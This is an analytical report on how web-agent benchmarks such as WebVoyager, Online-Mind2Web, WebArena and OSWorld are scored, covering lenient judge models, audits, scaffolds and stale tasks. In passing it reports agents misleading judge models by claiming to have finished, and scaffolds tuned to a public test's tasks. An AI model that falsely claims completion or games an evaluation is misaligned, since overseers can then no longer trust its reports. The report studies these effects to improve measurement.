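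A review of every run would have given the correct 70%.

The effect shrinks as agents improve, because there are fewer failed runs for the judge to wrongly pass. If Browser Use's judge passed 20% of failed runs, the agent's true success rate was about 86% rather than the reported 89.1%. If it passed 45%, as WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o did in one of Rosset and colleagues' tests, the true rate was about 80%. The "unknown" option probably kept the judge's error rate down by sending doubtful runs to people. Convergence instead had people check every verdict for its Proxy agent, which scored 82%.

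### One search and one click

Xue and colleagues tested how many WebVoyager tasks require operating a website. They built a simple search agent that writes one Google query, opens a result and checks whether the page contains the answer. It never sets a filter, fills in a form on a site or follows a menu. They sampled 100 tasks across the fifteen sites and judged the results by hand.

The search agent completed 51% of the WebVoyager tasks. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web it completed 22%, including nearly half of the easy tasks but 3% of the hard ones. The difference of 29 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so WebVoyager does contain a larger share of tasks that a search can solve.

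The search agent's 51% is also close to the original agent's 59.1%. With only 100 tasks in the sample, the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-4 (All Tools), which mostly read pages fetched through Bing, had scored only 30.8% on the full set, so the search agent's result may be partly due to a better model or search engine as well as to easy tasks.

Some developers shared this view. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the 87% score, describes most WebVoyager tasks as "relatively simple". Zunic wrote that the test mostly measures planning and includes few pages with a complicated structure.

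Easy tasks raise every agent's score, but they don't explain why later agents score higher than earlier ones, and they can even make progress look smaller. Suppose two agents both complete the 51% of tasks that a search can solve. If the first scores 59% overall, it completed 8 of every 49 remaining tasks, or 16%. If the second scores 87%, it completed 36 of every 49, or 73%. The real difference on the remaining tasks was probably smaller, because the early agent must have failed some of the easy tasks and completed more of the others.

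WebVoyager sets the page where an agent starts but does not require it to stay on that site. Newer agents may also score higher because they are better at finding answers elsewhere, even if they are no better at operating the fifteen websites.

### The Emergence AI audit

For the audit, two people independently reviewed each of the 643 tasks. They identified eleven problems, some in the tasks and others in how developers had run them.

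More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, most of which have now passed. Others depended on the time of day, such as a search for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now". About 15% of the tasks were so easy that they barely tested a web agent. One was to find the world record in the men's 100 meters, which a model can give from memory.

Some instructions do not match the intended task. One tells the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although it only needs to find one. A cautious agent might stop and ask for payment details, and reviewers might count that as either a success or a failure. They might also disagree about a request to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. One might accept a page of search results, while another expects the agent to name a paper.

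Where an agent connects from also matters. The sports site ESPN can show or hide ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's country, and sites in the European Union often show cookie notices that an agent has to dismiss. Agent-E's developers ran it from India. Most of the developers in the audit did not report a location.

Developers also handled blocked pages differently. The papers on Agent-E and Wilbur, another early agent, counted a CAPTCHA or a site outage as a failure. Most other developers did not report how they counted these runs. Two equally capable agents could therefore have different scores because one developer counted blocked runs as failures and the other left them out.

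Emergence AI then built a revised test of 535 tasks, with 35 for each of fourteen websites and 45 that start from a search engine. The revision changes several rules:

- Each task names the website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
- Dates are relative, such as 20 days from the day of the test, and a script fills them in.
- A person may help with a CAPTCHA, and a tester may repeat a run after an outage. A tester may not repeat a run because the agent made a mistake or crashed.
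- Two researchers judge every run against written criteria for that task.

The two researchers agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts. About a tenth of the tasks need deeper reasoning or more steps than before. One new task is to find Adobe's earnings release for the fourth quarter of 2023 and the earnings target it gives for the next quarter.

### Operator's 68.6%

OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking. The fastest task took 29 seconds and the slowest almost 23 minutes. Failed runs generally took longer than successful ones.

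Emergence AI sells agents that compete with Operator, so it had an interest in this result. It published the tasks and the reviewing tool, so others can repeat the test. The audit reports results only for Operator and does not show whether other agents' scores would fall as much on the revised tasks.

The gap of 18 points is not all inflation, because the revised test is harder. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose Operator completed all of the trivial 15% of tasks in OpenAI's test. Its success rate on the others was then

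(0.87 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 85%

If it had failed all the harder tasks, which make up a tenth of the revised test, and done as well as before on the rest, it would have scored 0.9 × 85%, or about 76%. The measured score is nearly 8 points lower, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Removing easy tasks and adding hard ones is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The requirement to use the named website could explain some of the remainder, as could changes to the websites or to Operator. OpenAI's use of GPT-4o as the judge could also explain some of it, but that effect is hard to estimate. The error rates that He and colleagues found for WebVoyager's original judge would make it underrate a strong agent, so that a measured 87% would correspond to a true rate of about 97%. Those error rates may not apply to Operator.

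Two other groups have tested OpenAI's agent on WebVoyager, and both also found much lower success rates than OpenAI did.

| Tester | Tasks | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | 608 | GPT-4o | 87.0% |
| Microsoft's Fara team, 2025 | 595 | Model | 70.9% |
| Browserbase, October 2025 | Same list for four models | People | 61.0% |
| Emergence AI, March 2026 | 535, revised | Two people per task | 68.6% |

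Microsoft and Browserbase tested a version of the agent that OpenAI offers to programmers, while Emergence AI tested the Operator product. OpenAI ran its own test in Operator's browser and allowed up to 200 steps, while Browserbase allowed 75. All three outside testers also had a commercial reason to prefer a lower score. Microsoft was presenting its own agent, and Browserbase was working with Google. But their results fall within 10 points of each other even though they used different tasks and judges, so OpenAI's 87% probably depended heavily on its own testing conditions.

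Gemini, the model from Browserbase's partner Google, also scored lower in Browserbase's test than in its developer's own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists 88.9% from Google's test and 79.9% from Browserbase's. People judged the runs in both, so a lenient judge model cannot explain the difference. Differences in the task list, the step limit or blocked pages are more likely causes. Gemini led OpenAI's agent by 19 points when Browserbase ran both on the same tasks on the same day, compared with 2 points in the developers' own figures.

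Testing by a competitor can also be unreliable because the sample is small. OpenAI's announcement compares its 87% with a previous best of 56% for agents that control a computer through the screen. Steel.dev lists 56% as the score for Anthropic's agent and traces it to Kura, a rival developer that tested the agent on just 50 tasks. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 14 percentage points.

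### When a website blocks the agent

A live test also measures whether the websites let the agent in. Many sites try to detect automated visitors and may show them a CAPTCHA or refuse to load. Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes do this, even though WebVoyager chose sites expected to be free of CAPTCHAs.

Liu and colleagues had to run the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks separately because the site blocked their browser for identifying itself as an ordinary desktop version of Chrome. The tasks ran once they removed that label. Those tasks make up 7% of their set, so this setting could have changed the overall score by several points.

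Le's *#1 on WebVoyager* reports how often this kind of problem affected four agents in May 2026. The company TinyFish commissioned the test from Mersault, which ran the agents on 641 tasks with the same time limits. The agents used a Claude Sonnet model wherever their settings allowed, and GPT-4o judged every run. The last two columns of the table convert the published percentages into approximate numbers of tasks.

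| Agent | Score | Blocks, crashes and timeouts | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyFish | 91.1% | 43 | 14 |
| Browser Use | 88.3% | 3 | 66 |
| Smooth | 86.6% | 22 | 62 |
| Notte | 84.2% | 80 | 21 |

TinyFish paid for the test and came first, but its lead over Browser Use is within the margin of error of about 3 points. The agents' causes of failure differ much more than their scores. Notte came last, but it gave wrong answers on only about a third as many tasks as Browser Use. If the test had excluded runs that ended in a block, crash or timeout, Notte would have scored about 96% and Browser Use about 90%.

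That adjustment probably makes Notte look better than it is, because most of its failures in this group were timeouts. A timeout can occur because a page is slow or because the agent is stuck, so developers who treat all timeouts as technical problems may be overlooking some failures of reasoning.

The test also allows a rough comparison over time. Browser Use scored 88.3%, almost the same as the 89.1% its developers reported in December 2024, although it had a newer model. But Mersault kept nearly all the tasks and did not correct the judge's verdicts by hand. These rule changes could hide an improvement of about 7 points, the difference between the new score and the earlier run's worst-case figure of 81.5%.

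The service that hosts the browser can also affect the result. In a separate test, *Web Bench*, Skyvern ran its agent on its own browser service and on Browserbase's. The agent reached more websites and encountered fewer blocks on Skyvern's service. Skyvern sells that service, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. If it is right, blocked pages may have lowered the scores of all four models in Browserbase's WebVoyager test, including the 61.0% for OpenAI's agent.

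## Online-Mind2Web: the same 300 tasks from 2025 to 2026

WebVoyager scores are hard to compare because each developer edited the task list and chose a judge. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues released in April 2025, has a single list of 300 tasks that its creators maintain, and people judged the first agents under one set of rules. Of these, OpenAI's Operator scored highest, at 61.3%. By July 2026, Yutori's Navigator n1.5 agent had scored 97.3%, also judged by people.

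### Building the list

Xue and colleagues started with 650 random Mind2Web tasks, 47% of which no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. If tasks went stale at a steady rate over the two years since Mind2Web's release, about 27% of the remaining tasks did so each year. Fewer than 47% had become impossible, because some tasks could still be done and only their recorded solutions no longer matched the site.

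They also excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. The final list contains 167 original Mind2Web tasks (chosen to be as different from each other as possible), 24 rewritten ones, and 75 new ones on high-traffic sites. The other 34 come from Mind2Web-Live, a 2024 test that had already moved some Mind2Web tasks to live websites. Mind2Web-Live has only about 100 tasks, and a program scores them by checking whether the agent reached certain "key nodes", such as a specific web address or page element. A redesigned site can break these checks. Online-Mind2Web instead uses human reviewers and WebJudge.

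The 300 tasks cover 136 websites, with about two tasks per site, compared with more than 40 per site in WebVoyager. If one site blocks an agent, this therefore lowers the agent's score by less than one percentage point on average.

Difficulty depends on how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium ones 6 to 10, and the 74 hard ones at least 11. One easy example in Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* is to open the reviews of a beef sirloin recipe. A hard one is to find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa.

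Each task starts on a fixed page, and Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google Search. This removes the shortcut that let a simple search agent complete about half of a sample of WebVoyager tasks.

### Six agents under one set of rules

The April 2025 comparison, described in the original blog post by Xue and colleagues, covered five agents. They added Claude Computer Use 3.7 in May, but some recent accounts still rely on the first version. Kohli (2026), in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, writes that every agent except Operator scored around 30%, which leaves out Claude 3.7's 56.3%.

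SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with at most 25 steps per task. The two Claude agents worked from screenshots in an ordinary Chrome browser, and Operator worked in OpenAI's remote browser.

| Agent | Easy (83) | Medium (143) | Hard (74) | All (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
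| SeeAct | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |

Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* gives the breakdown by difficulty for five of the agents. Operator's hard score comes from TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%*, and its medium score follows from the other figures.

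Xue and colleagues titled their paper *An Illusion of Progress?*, and the last four rows of the table support that description. SeeAct dates from January 2024, and none of the three later agents in those rows beat it. The margin of error for a difference between any two of the four agents is about 7 points, so they are effectively tied.

But SeeAct ran on GPT-4o here, not the older GPT-4V it originally used. The comparison therefore tests the scaffolds, and it suggests that the newer designs of Browser Use and Agent-E were no better than SeeAct's with the same model. It doesn't show that web agents didn't improve during 2024, because switching SeeAct to GPT-4o upgraded that agent too.

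The results also cast doubt on the WebVoyager scores of the time. Browser Use had reported 89.1% on WebVoyager and Operator 87.0%, but on these tasks Browser Use scored 31 points below Operator. The 25-step limit may explain part of Browser Use's drop, since it had averaged 36 steps on WebVoyager's Google Flights tasks.

The first two rows show real progress. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 attempted the same tasks with the same software, and human judges scored both. Claude 3.7 scored 27 points higher, with a margin of error of about 8 points, even though Xue and colleagues had turned off its extended reasoning and limited it to 50 steps to save money. The two models came out only four months apart, in October 2024 and February 2025.

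The two readings are compatible because new scaffolds around GPT-4o brought little improvement in 2024, and then two agents built on newer models roughly doubled the best score.

### Operator's steps and its mistakes

Xue and colleagues measured efficiency by comparing the agent's steps with a person's on every task the agent completed:

E = average of (agent's steps ÷ person's steps)

E was 2.6 for Operator and about 1 for the other agents. Operator explored websites extensively and spent up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. The others tended to commit to one approach and could get stuck.

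SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E were limited to 25 steps, too few to work as Operator did on hard tasks. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and at that ratio even the shortest hard task would take about 29. Easy tasks would take at most 13, so the limit should rarely matter there. Operator still beat SeeAct by 23 points on easy tasks, and Claude 3.7 beat SeeAct by 30. A larger step budget may have increased Operator's lead on the hard tasks, but it can't account for the whole lead.

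Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation mistakes made up another 19.6%. In a search for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, Operator set the range to 2001 to 2012. In another task, it failed to set a time slider for flights arriving between 8 and 11 p.m. It also overlooked unusual features that some sites required.

Operator could correct some of its own mistakes. When it had to find black blazers in size M on Uniqlo's site, it clicked blue by accident and then fixed the error. The weaker agents more often typed all the requirements into a search box and accepted the results. Three of them each made a single loose query when asked for the cheapest Samsung or LG monitor of a certain size with a 4K IPS display.

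### The scores that followed

The table lists the main later results. The last column shows whether outsiders can examine the runs, and a dash means this is unclear.

| Agent | Date | Score | Who judged | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | Oct. 2025 | 69.0% | People | Verdicts |
| Navigator n1 (Yutori) | Nov. 2025 | 78.7% | People at Halluminate | Verdicts |
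| Blink (Nanite Foundry) | Feb. 2026 | 100% | People at Careerflow | — |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Mar. 2026 | 92.8% | Not disclosed | None |
| Browser Use Cloud | By Apr. 2026 | 97% | Its developer's judge model | Results and judgments |
| Navigator n1.5 (Yutori) | July 2026 | 97.3% | People at Ohio State and Careerflow | — |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 90.2% | Yutori | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 84.1% | Browserbase's judge model | — |
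| Handoff (Hark) | After July 2026 | 97.67% | People at Careerflow | — |
| GPT-5.5 in CUAWright (Microsoft) | Oct. 2026 | 89.4% | Official automatic judge | — |

Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) names Halluminate as the reviewer of Navigator n1. The two companies had built a different web-agent test together, so Halluminate was not a complete outsider. The Ohio State team behind Online-Mind2Web has published verdicts for individual tasks, including Navigator n1's, in the OSU NLP Group's *Online_Mind2Web_Leaderboard*, so others can see which tasks the agent completed, though not how.

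OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using screenshots alone, compared with 70.9% for Agent Mode in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. If the same judge scored both, OpenAI's agents improved a lot, but Müller notes that the company did not publish the judge, the scaffold or the results for individual tasks.

Müller runs Browser Use, so he was writing about a competitor. His company's 97% comes from a judge the company built with Anthropic's agent software. He argues that the original judge is out of date because it relies on screenshots. Browser Use's agent now writes code that can extract thousands of items without displaying them on a page, so a judge that has only screenshots may mistake a correct result for a fabricated one. The objection is reasonable, but the 97% still depends on a judge designed by the agent's developer. The company did publish its prompts, results and judgments.

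His comparison table also shows how errors can enter such lists. It gives a rival, TinyFish, 81%, apparently its score on the hard tasks only, while Steel.dev lists 90.0% for all 300 tasks.

Navigator n1.5 has better evidence behind it. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports 94.5% from an internal evaluation and 97.3% from a review by the Ohio State team and the company Careerflow. Outside reviewers don't usually give higher scores than the developer. Yutori labels the higher figure June 2026, a month after its original announcement, so it may come from a new run.

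Yutori itself also judged Muse Spark 1.1, following the official guidelines. It says Claude Opus 4.8's score came from an automatic judge that Browserbase made.

Careerflow became the test's official human evaluator in July 2026. Several reviewers examine each run, and a further check resolves disagreements. *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, published by Careerflow, says that the company has no stake in the outcome. The agent's developer pays Careerflow $3,500 for 300 runs, and part of the money goes to the Ohio State team. This arrangement is common for audits, but it gives the reviewers a commercial reason to keep developers happy.

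The same page lists Handoff at 97.67%. Handoff is missing from a list that Yutori updated on July 20, so its result probably came after that date. Another row lists ACT-2, from the Korean company Enhans, with the same scores that its predecessor ACT-1 had in 2025, which looks like a copying error.

Blink's 100% is harder to interpret. Jain (2026) announced it in *Online Mind2Web* as the first perfect score. Careerflow's case study describes reviewers who flagged problem runs for the developer. In one run, the requested chart was just below the visible part of the page, and the reviewers marked the task for a re-run. In another, the agent used a list of "top buys" for 2026 when the user had asked for 2025, and the reviewers left the decision to Blink's team. If Blink repeated some tasks after feedback, its score isn't comparable with one from single attempts.

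The scores of 97%, 97.3% and 97.67% correspond to 291, 292 and 293 completed tasks. A difference of one or two tasks is too small to show which agent is best, even with identical judges. The 95% Wilson interval for 292 successes out of 300 is 94.8% to 98.6%.

### People and WebJudge disagree about 2025

Three of the agents have scores from both people and WebJudge, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge for Operator, as the official rules require.

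| Agent | People | WebJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 points |
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% | 14.0 points |

How much agents improved in 2025 therefore depends on whether people or WebJudge scored them. Navigator n1 beat Operator by 17 points in the human scores but by only 6 in WebJudge's, which is within the margin of error of about 8 points. Gemini was also well ahead of Operator in the human scores, but a point behind it in WebJudge's.

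WebJudge may have become stricter in effect because newer agents found valid solutions that its rules reject. For example, its rules require an agent to use a site's sorting function when the user asks for the cheapest item, unless the page already shows every item. But human standards may also have changed, since Xue and colleagues organized the review of Operator and Halluminate reviewed Navigator n1. Having the same reviewers judge both sets of runs would show which explanation is right.

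Yutori found a similar problem with two Claude models. Human reviewers had scored Claude 4.0 at 61.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0%. When Yutori ran both models itself and scored them with WebJudge, the order reversed: Claude 4.0 got 47.7% and Claude 4.5 got 59.3%. These were different runs, so the change of judge is only one possible cause. Yutori also asked people to compare agents' work on real monitoring tasks, and Claude 4.5 came closest to Yutori's own Navigator. Yutori concluded that earlier tests had probably underrated Claude 4.5.

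The improvement by 2026 is large enough to show whichever judge is used. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% in a Microsoft team's test, working from screenshots and clicking on coordinates. Lu, Lee and colleagues used the official automatic evaluation for their own agent and compared its score with this figure. Operator, which also worked from screenshots, scored 58.3% under WebJudge. If the same judge graded both GPT-5.4 and Operator, the improvement was 25 points, with a margin of error of about 7.

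OpenAI's 92.8% is 9 points higher than that 83.4%, though both tests used the same model and screenshots. WebJudge had scored Gemini and Navigator n1 lower than people did, by 12 to 14 points, so human reviewers could well have given the Microsoft runs more than 90%. OpenAI's figure is plausible if people or a lenient model judged its runs.

However, WebJudge doesn't reject successful runs at a constant rate. In 2025 it rejected 16% of Operator's. At that rate, a perfect agent would score 84%, but the CUAWright agent with GPT-5.5 reached 89.4%. Lu and colleagues instructed their agent to save screenshots at critical points so that the official judge could evaluate it. A judge makes fewer false rejections when the evidence is easy to find, so an agent can score higher by documenting its work better.

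### The same model in different scaffolds

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University, Kapoor and colleagues ran several models in both SeeAct and Browser-Use. The results on HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page separate the model's effect on scores from the scaffold's better than developers' announcements do.

| Model | Released | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug. 2025 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
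| o3 | Apr. 2025 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb. 2025 | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb. 2025 | 26.7% | 29.0% |

The scores of GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 each differed by 10 points depending on the scaffold. SeeAct gained about as much from a much newer model, scoring 30.7% with GPT-4o in the human-judged comparison and 42.3% with GPT-5 at HAL, although the tests took place at different times and the judging may have differed.

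The scaffold can also affect whether a new model appears better. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 by 8 points in SeeAct, just outside the margin of error, but by less than 2 points in Browser-Use.

HAL's best score, 42.3%, is well below the 61.3% that Operator had reached months earlier. This does not mean that Operator's model was better than GPT-5, because a poorly suited scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 scored 28.3% and 38.3% in HAL's two scaffolds. When it clicked on screen positions directly, human reviewers gave it 56.3%, and WebJudge gave the same runs 47.3%. HAL's figures are therefore useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, but they understate what the models can do with better scaffolds.

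HAL has stopped adding new models while its researchers concentrate on reliability, and it has no results for GPT-5.4 or any other model from 2026. Some of its cost figures are also wrong. According to a notice of October 5, 2026, the software counted some responses twice, which doubled the reported cost for some models but not others. HAL lists a cost of $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct, a ratio of about 9. The true ratio is about 5 if only the Claude figure was doubled, or about 18 if only the GPT-5 figure was.

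The closest 2026 counterpart to HAL's comparison is Microsoft's work on agents that control the browser by writing code in a terminal. The table shows GPT-5.4's results in several settings.

| Setting | Tester | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | OpenAI | Not disclosed | 92.8% |
| Screenshots and coordinate clicks | Microsoft | Automatic | 83.4% |
| Terminal, Webwright | Microsoft | Official automatic judge | 86.7% |
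| Terminal, CUAWright | Microsoft | Official automatic judge | 88.1% |

The 4.7-point rise from 83.4% to 88.1%, which Lu and colleagues call a substantial improvement in *CUAWright*, is within the margin of error of nearly 6 points. On hard tasks alone, the score rose from 76.6% to 88.8%, just outside the margin of about 12 points. A terminal probably helps with long tasks, but these results are weaker evidence of that than the overall comparison suggests.

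A newer model made little difference once the score was this high. GPT-5.5 scored 1.3 points more than GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold. Lu, Xu and colleagues report in *Webwright* that GPT-5.4 scored 86.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.7%. But Claude did better on the hard tasks, with 80.5% to GPT-5.4's 76.6%, a difference of about three tasks.

Agents reached about 82% with a budget of 50 steps and gained another 3 to 4 points with 100. When an agent first reports that it has finished, Webwright requires it to rerun its final program in an empty folder, save logs and screenshots, and check the result. This may prevent some errors, and it produces a clean record for the judge.

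These comparisons suggest that the rise since 2025 comes from both models and scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% with screenshots and clicks, so most of the improvement over Operator doesn't require a terminal. But developers at the top of the leaderboard changed both the model and the scaffold. Navigator n1 could only click, type and scroll, while n1.5 is a new model that can also read a page's code and run JavaScript. In one Yutori demonstration, the added tools reduced an information-gathering task from 22 steps to 5. Yutori's published scores don't show how much of the 18.6-point rise between the versions came from the tools and how much from training.

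### How many tasks have changed

The test's creators promised to replace tasks that stop working, and after seven months, on November 3, 2025, they updated 36 of the 300 tasks (12%), according to Hugging Face's *Online-Mind2Web*. The project's documentation says replacements should use the same websites and take about the same number of steps.

The published percentages suggest that the new tasks were similar in length. The scores by difficulty for Navigator n1 and n1.5 both fit a list of 81 easy, 143 medium and 76 hard tasks, compared with 83, 143 and 74 originally. Handoff's 95.04% on medium tasks fits 134 successes out of 141, so its developers apparently ran yet another slightly different list.

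The November update complicates the comparison between Gemini and Navigator n1. Gemini's human verdicts date from late September, and Navigator's date from mid-November, after the creators had changed 36 tasks. Some of Gemini's failures may therefore have been on tasks that nobody could complete. Navigator completed 29 more tasks than Gemini, but the changes are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because Gemini would have to have failed nearly all the replaced tasks because they no longer worked.

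A similar calculation shows that replacements can't explain the rise from Operator to Navigator n1.5. Operator completed 184 tasks and n1.5 completed 292. Suppose that Operator had failed all 36 of the tasks that were later changed, and that n1.5 completed all 36 of the new versions. On the other 264 tasks, their scores would be

Operator: 184 ÷ 264 = 69.7%

Navigator n1.5: (292 − 36) ÷ 264 = 97.0%

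Even in this worst case, the newer agent scores 27 points higher on the tasks that did not change. The calculation assumes that no more tasks were replaced before n1.5's test, which the matching task counts suggest but don't prove. The websites also changed between the two tests, and a redesign can make the same task easier or harder. Running an older agent again on the current list would show how much these changes affected the comparison.

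### Tuning to a public test

Developers have had access to the tasks since April 2025. The OSU NLP Group asks them not to use the tasks for training, but a team can still improve its score by studying failures and adjusting the scaffold.

Browser Use automated this process by giving Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, access to its evaluation system. In each session, Claude Code went through 20 cycles of examining failed runs, changing the web agent and testing the result, and many sessions ran in parallel. Müller reports that the most valuable change was to let the web agent use Python to read pages and extract data. The other gains came from fixing hundreds of unusual cases.

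Using Python to read pages should help with almost any website, but fixes for unusual cases may help only with the tasks that revealed them. Müller acknowledges that the loop tends to overfit, learning the particular test instead of the general skill. His team rejected changes that applied to only one task, and the loop used only part of the data. He says that scores also rose on older sets of tasks that the loop had never used, but he gives no figures for those sets and no separate score for the Online-Mind2Web tasks kept out of the loop.

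Between n1 and n1.5, Navigator's score rose from 78.7% to 97.3% on Online-Mind2Web and from 72.0% to 88.0% on Navi-Bench v2, where programs check the state of the website. If the improvement had come only from tuning to Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, the Navi-Bench score should have stayed about the same. This evidence is limited because Yutori built Navi-Bench and trained n1 with the same kind of reward.

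GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web in OpenAI's test and 68.0% on Navi-Bench v2 in Yutori's. Possible reasons for the 25-point gap include tuning, harder tasks, stricter checks and a scaffold that suited Yutori's own model better.

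## Copies of websites and desktops with coded checks

Testers can reset a sandbox and usually score its tasks with coded checks, so a higher score is less likely to come from a changed page or a lenient judge than it is on a live site. On the three best-known sandbox tests, WebArena, VisualWebArena and OSWorld, the best agents in the original papers completed between 12% and 16% of the tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the tasks in a corrected version of WebArena and 75.0% in a corrected version of OSWorld.

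### What the tests host

Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's sites by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories. WebArena hosts a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum with 127,390 posts, a copy of the code-sharing site GitLab with 300 repositories, and the administration pages of an online store. It also hosts a map of the northeastern United States and an offline copy of the English Wikipedia.

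The agent starts logged in as a user with a history, such as a shopper who has placed more than 35 orders in two years. Tasks can therefore include finding out when the user last bought shampoo or deleting a scammer's reviews. Zhou and colleagues made the 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates with different names and values.

Each site runs in a Docker container, a package that holds the site's software and data. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes a minute at most.

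*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reused the shop and the forum and added a site for classified ads with 65,955 listings. All 910 tasks require the agent to look at pictures. About a quarter include a picture in the instruction, such as a photo of a man with a request for something like what he is wearing.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a whole desktop. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that runs the Ubuntu operating system with programs such as Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and an email client. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one program. Before each task, software restores a saved copy of the machine, downloads the necessary files and opens the right windows, so the agent often starts partway through a piece of work. Nine computer science students spent about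 1,800 hours writing and checking the tasks.

### How a check decides

A WebArena check can examine the agent's answer, the address of the page where it stopped, or the data stored on the site.

| What the check examines | Task | Rule for success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" |
| Contents of the answer | Find the customer with a given phone number | The answer contains the customer's name and email address |
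| Meaning of the answer | Compare walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 finds the answer equivalent to 2h58min and 21min |
| Address | Open the merge requests assigned to the user | The address matches the right GitLab page |
| Stored data | Post a question about needing a car in New York | The post is in the right forum and contains certain words |

In the last task, the user wants the agent to ask on the forum "whether I need a car in NYC". When the agent stops, the program finds the address of the user's latest post and checks whether it contains "/f/nyc", the address of the New York forum. It then opens the post, extracts its text with a line of JavaScript and checks whether the text contains "a car in NYC". If both checks succeed, the agent has completed the task.

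However, the program checks very little of the post. It would fail a post that reads "Should I keep my car if I move to New York?" and pass one that reads "I hate having a car in NYC."

Some checks also use a model. In WebArena, 82 of the 812 tasks need GPT-4 to compare the agent's answer with the stored one. This is a much smaller job than judging a whole trajectory, and in 49 of these tasks GPT-4 only has to recognize a date or a length of time in a different format. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. VisualWebArena uses models for harder judgments. When the user wants something like what a man in a picture is wearing, the program opens the wish list and uses a small image-reading model to check whether the item is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

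OSWorld's tasks are so varied that Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the program retrieves Chrome's cookie file from the virtual machine and checks whether any of them remain. For an office task, it may compare a saved spreadsheet with a correct one. An agent can't pass such a check by claiming to have finished, which is how some agents misled the judge models on live tests.

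### The first scores and the human baselines

| Test | Best agent in the original paper | People |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023) | GPT-4, 14.41% | 78.24% |
| VisualWebArena (2024) | GPT-4V with numbered boxes, 16.37% | 88.70% |
| OSWorld (2024) | GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, 12.24% | 72.36% |

Even these low scores overstate what the agents could do, because each test includes some impossible tasks. On WebArena, an agent should answer "N/A" when the user asks for a shop's phone number that the site doesn't give. The published percentages imply that 36 tasks are impossible and that GPT-4 earned 16 of its 117 successes on them. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would score 4.4%, and the PaLM 2 model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored 5.05%.

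OSWorld has 30 impossible tasks, so an agent that immediately declared every task impossible would score 8.1%. Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input, and only five scored higher. This strategy would work less well on VisualWebArena because the agent has to explain why a task is impossible, and a model then compares the explanation with the correct one.

The instructions also affected GPT-4's score. When Zhou and colleagues told the model to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks, and its score fell from 14.41% to 11.70%.

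The human baselines come from small groups of students. Five graduate students in computer science attempted 170 WebArena tasks, one from each of 170 templates. About half their failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the user had asked for a travel time. Xie and colleagues later had students do 100 WebArena tasks under their own conditions, and those students completed 88%, 10 points more than the first group. That difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the baseline seems to depend on who takes part and how carefully they work.

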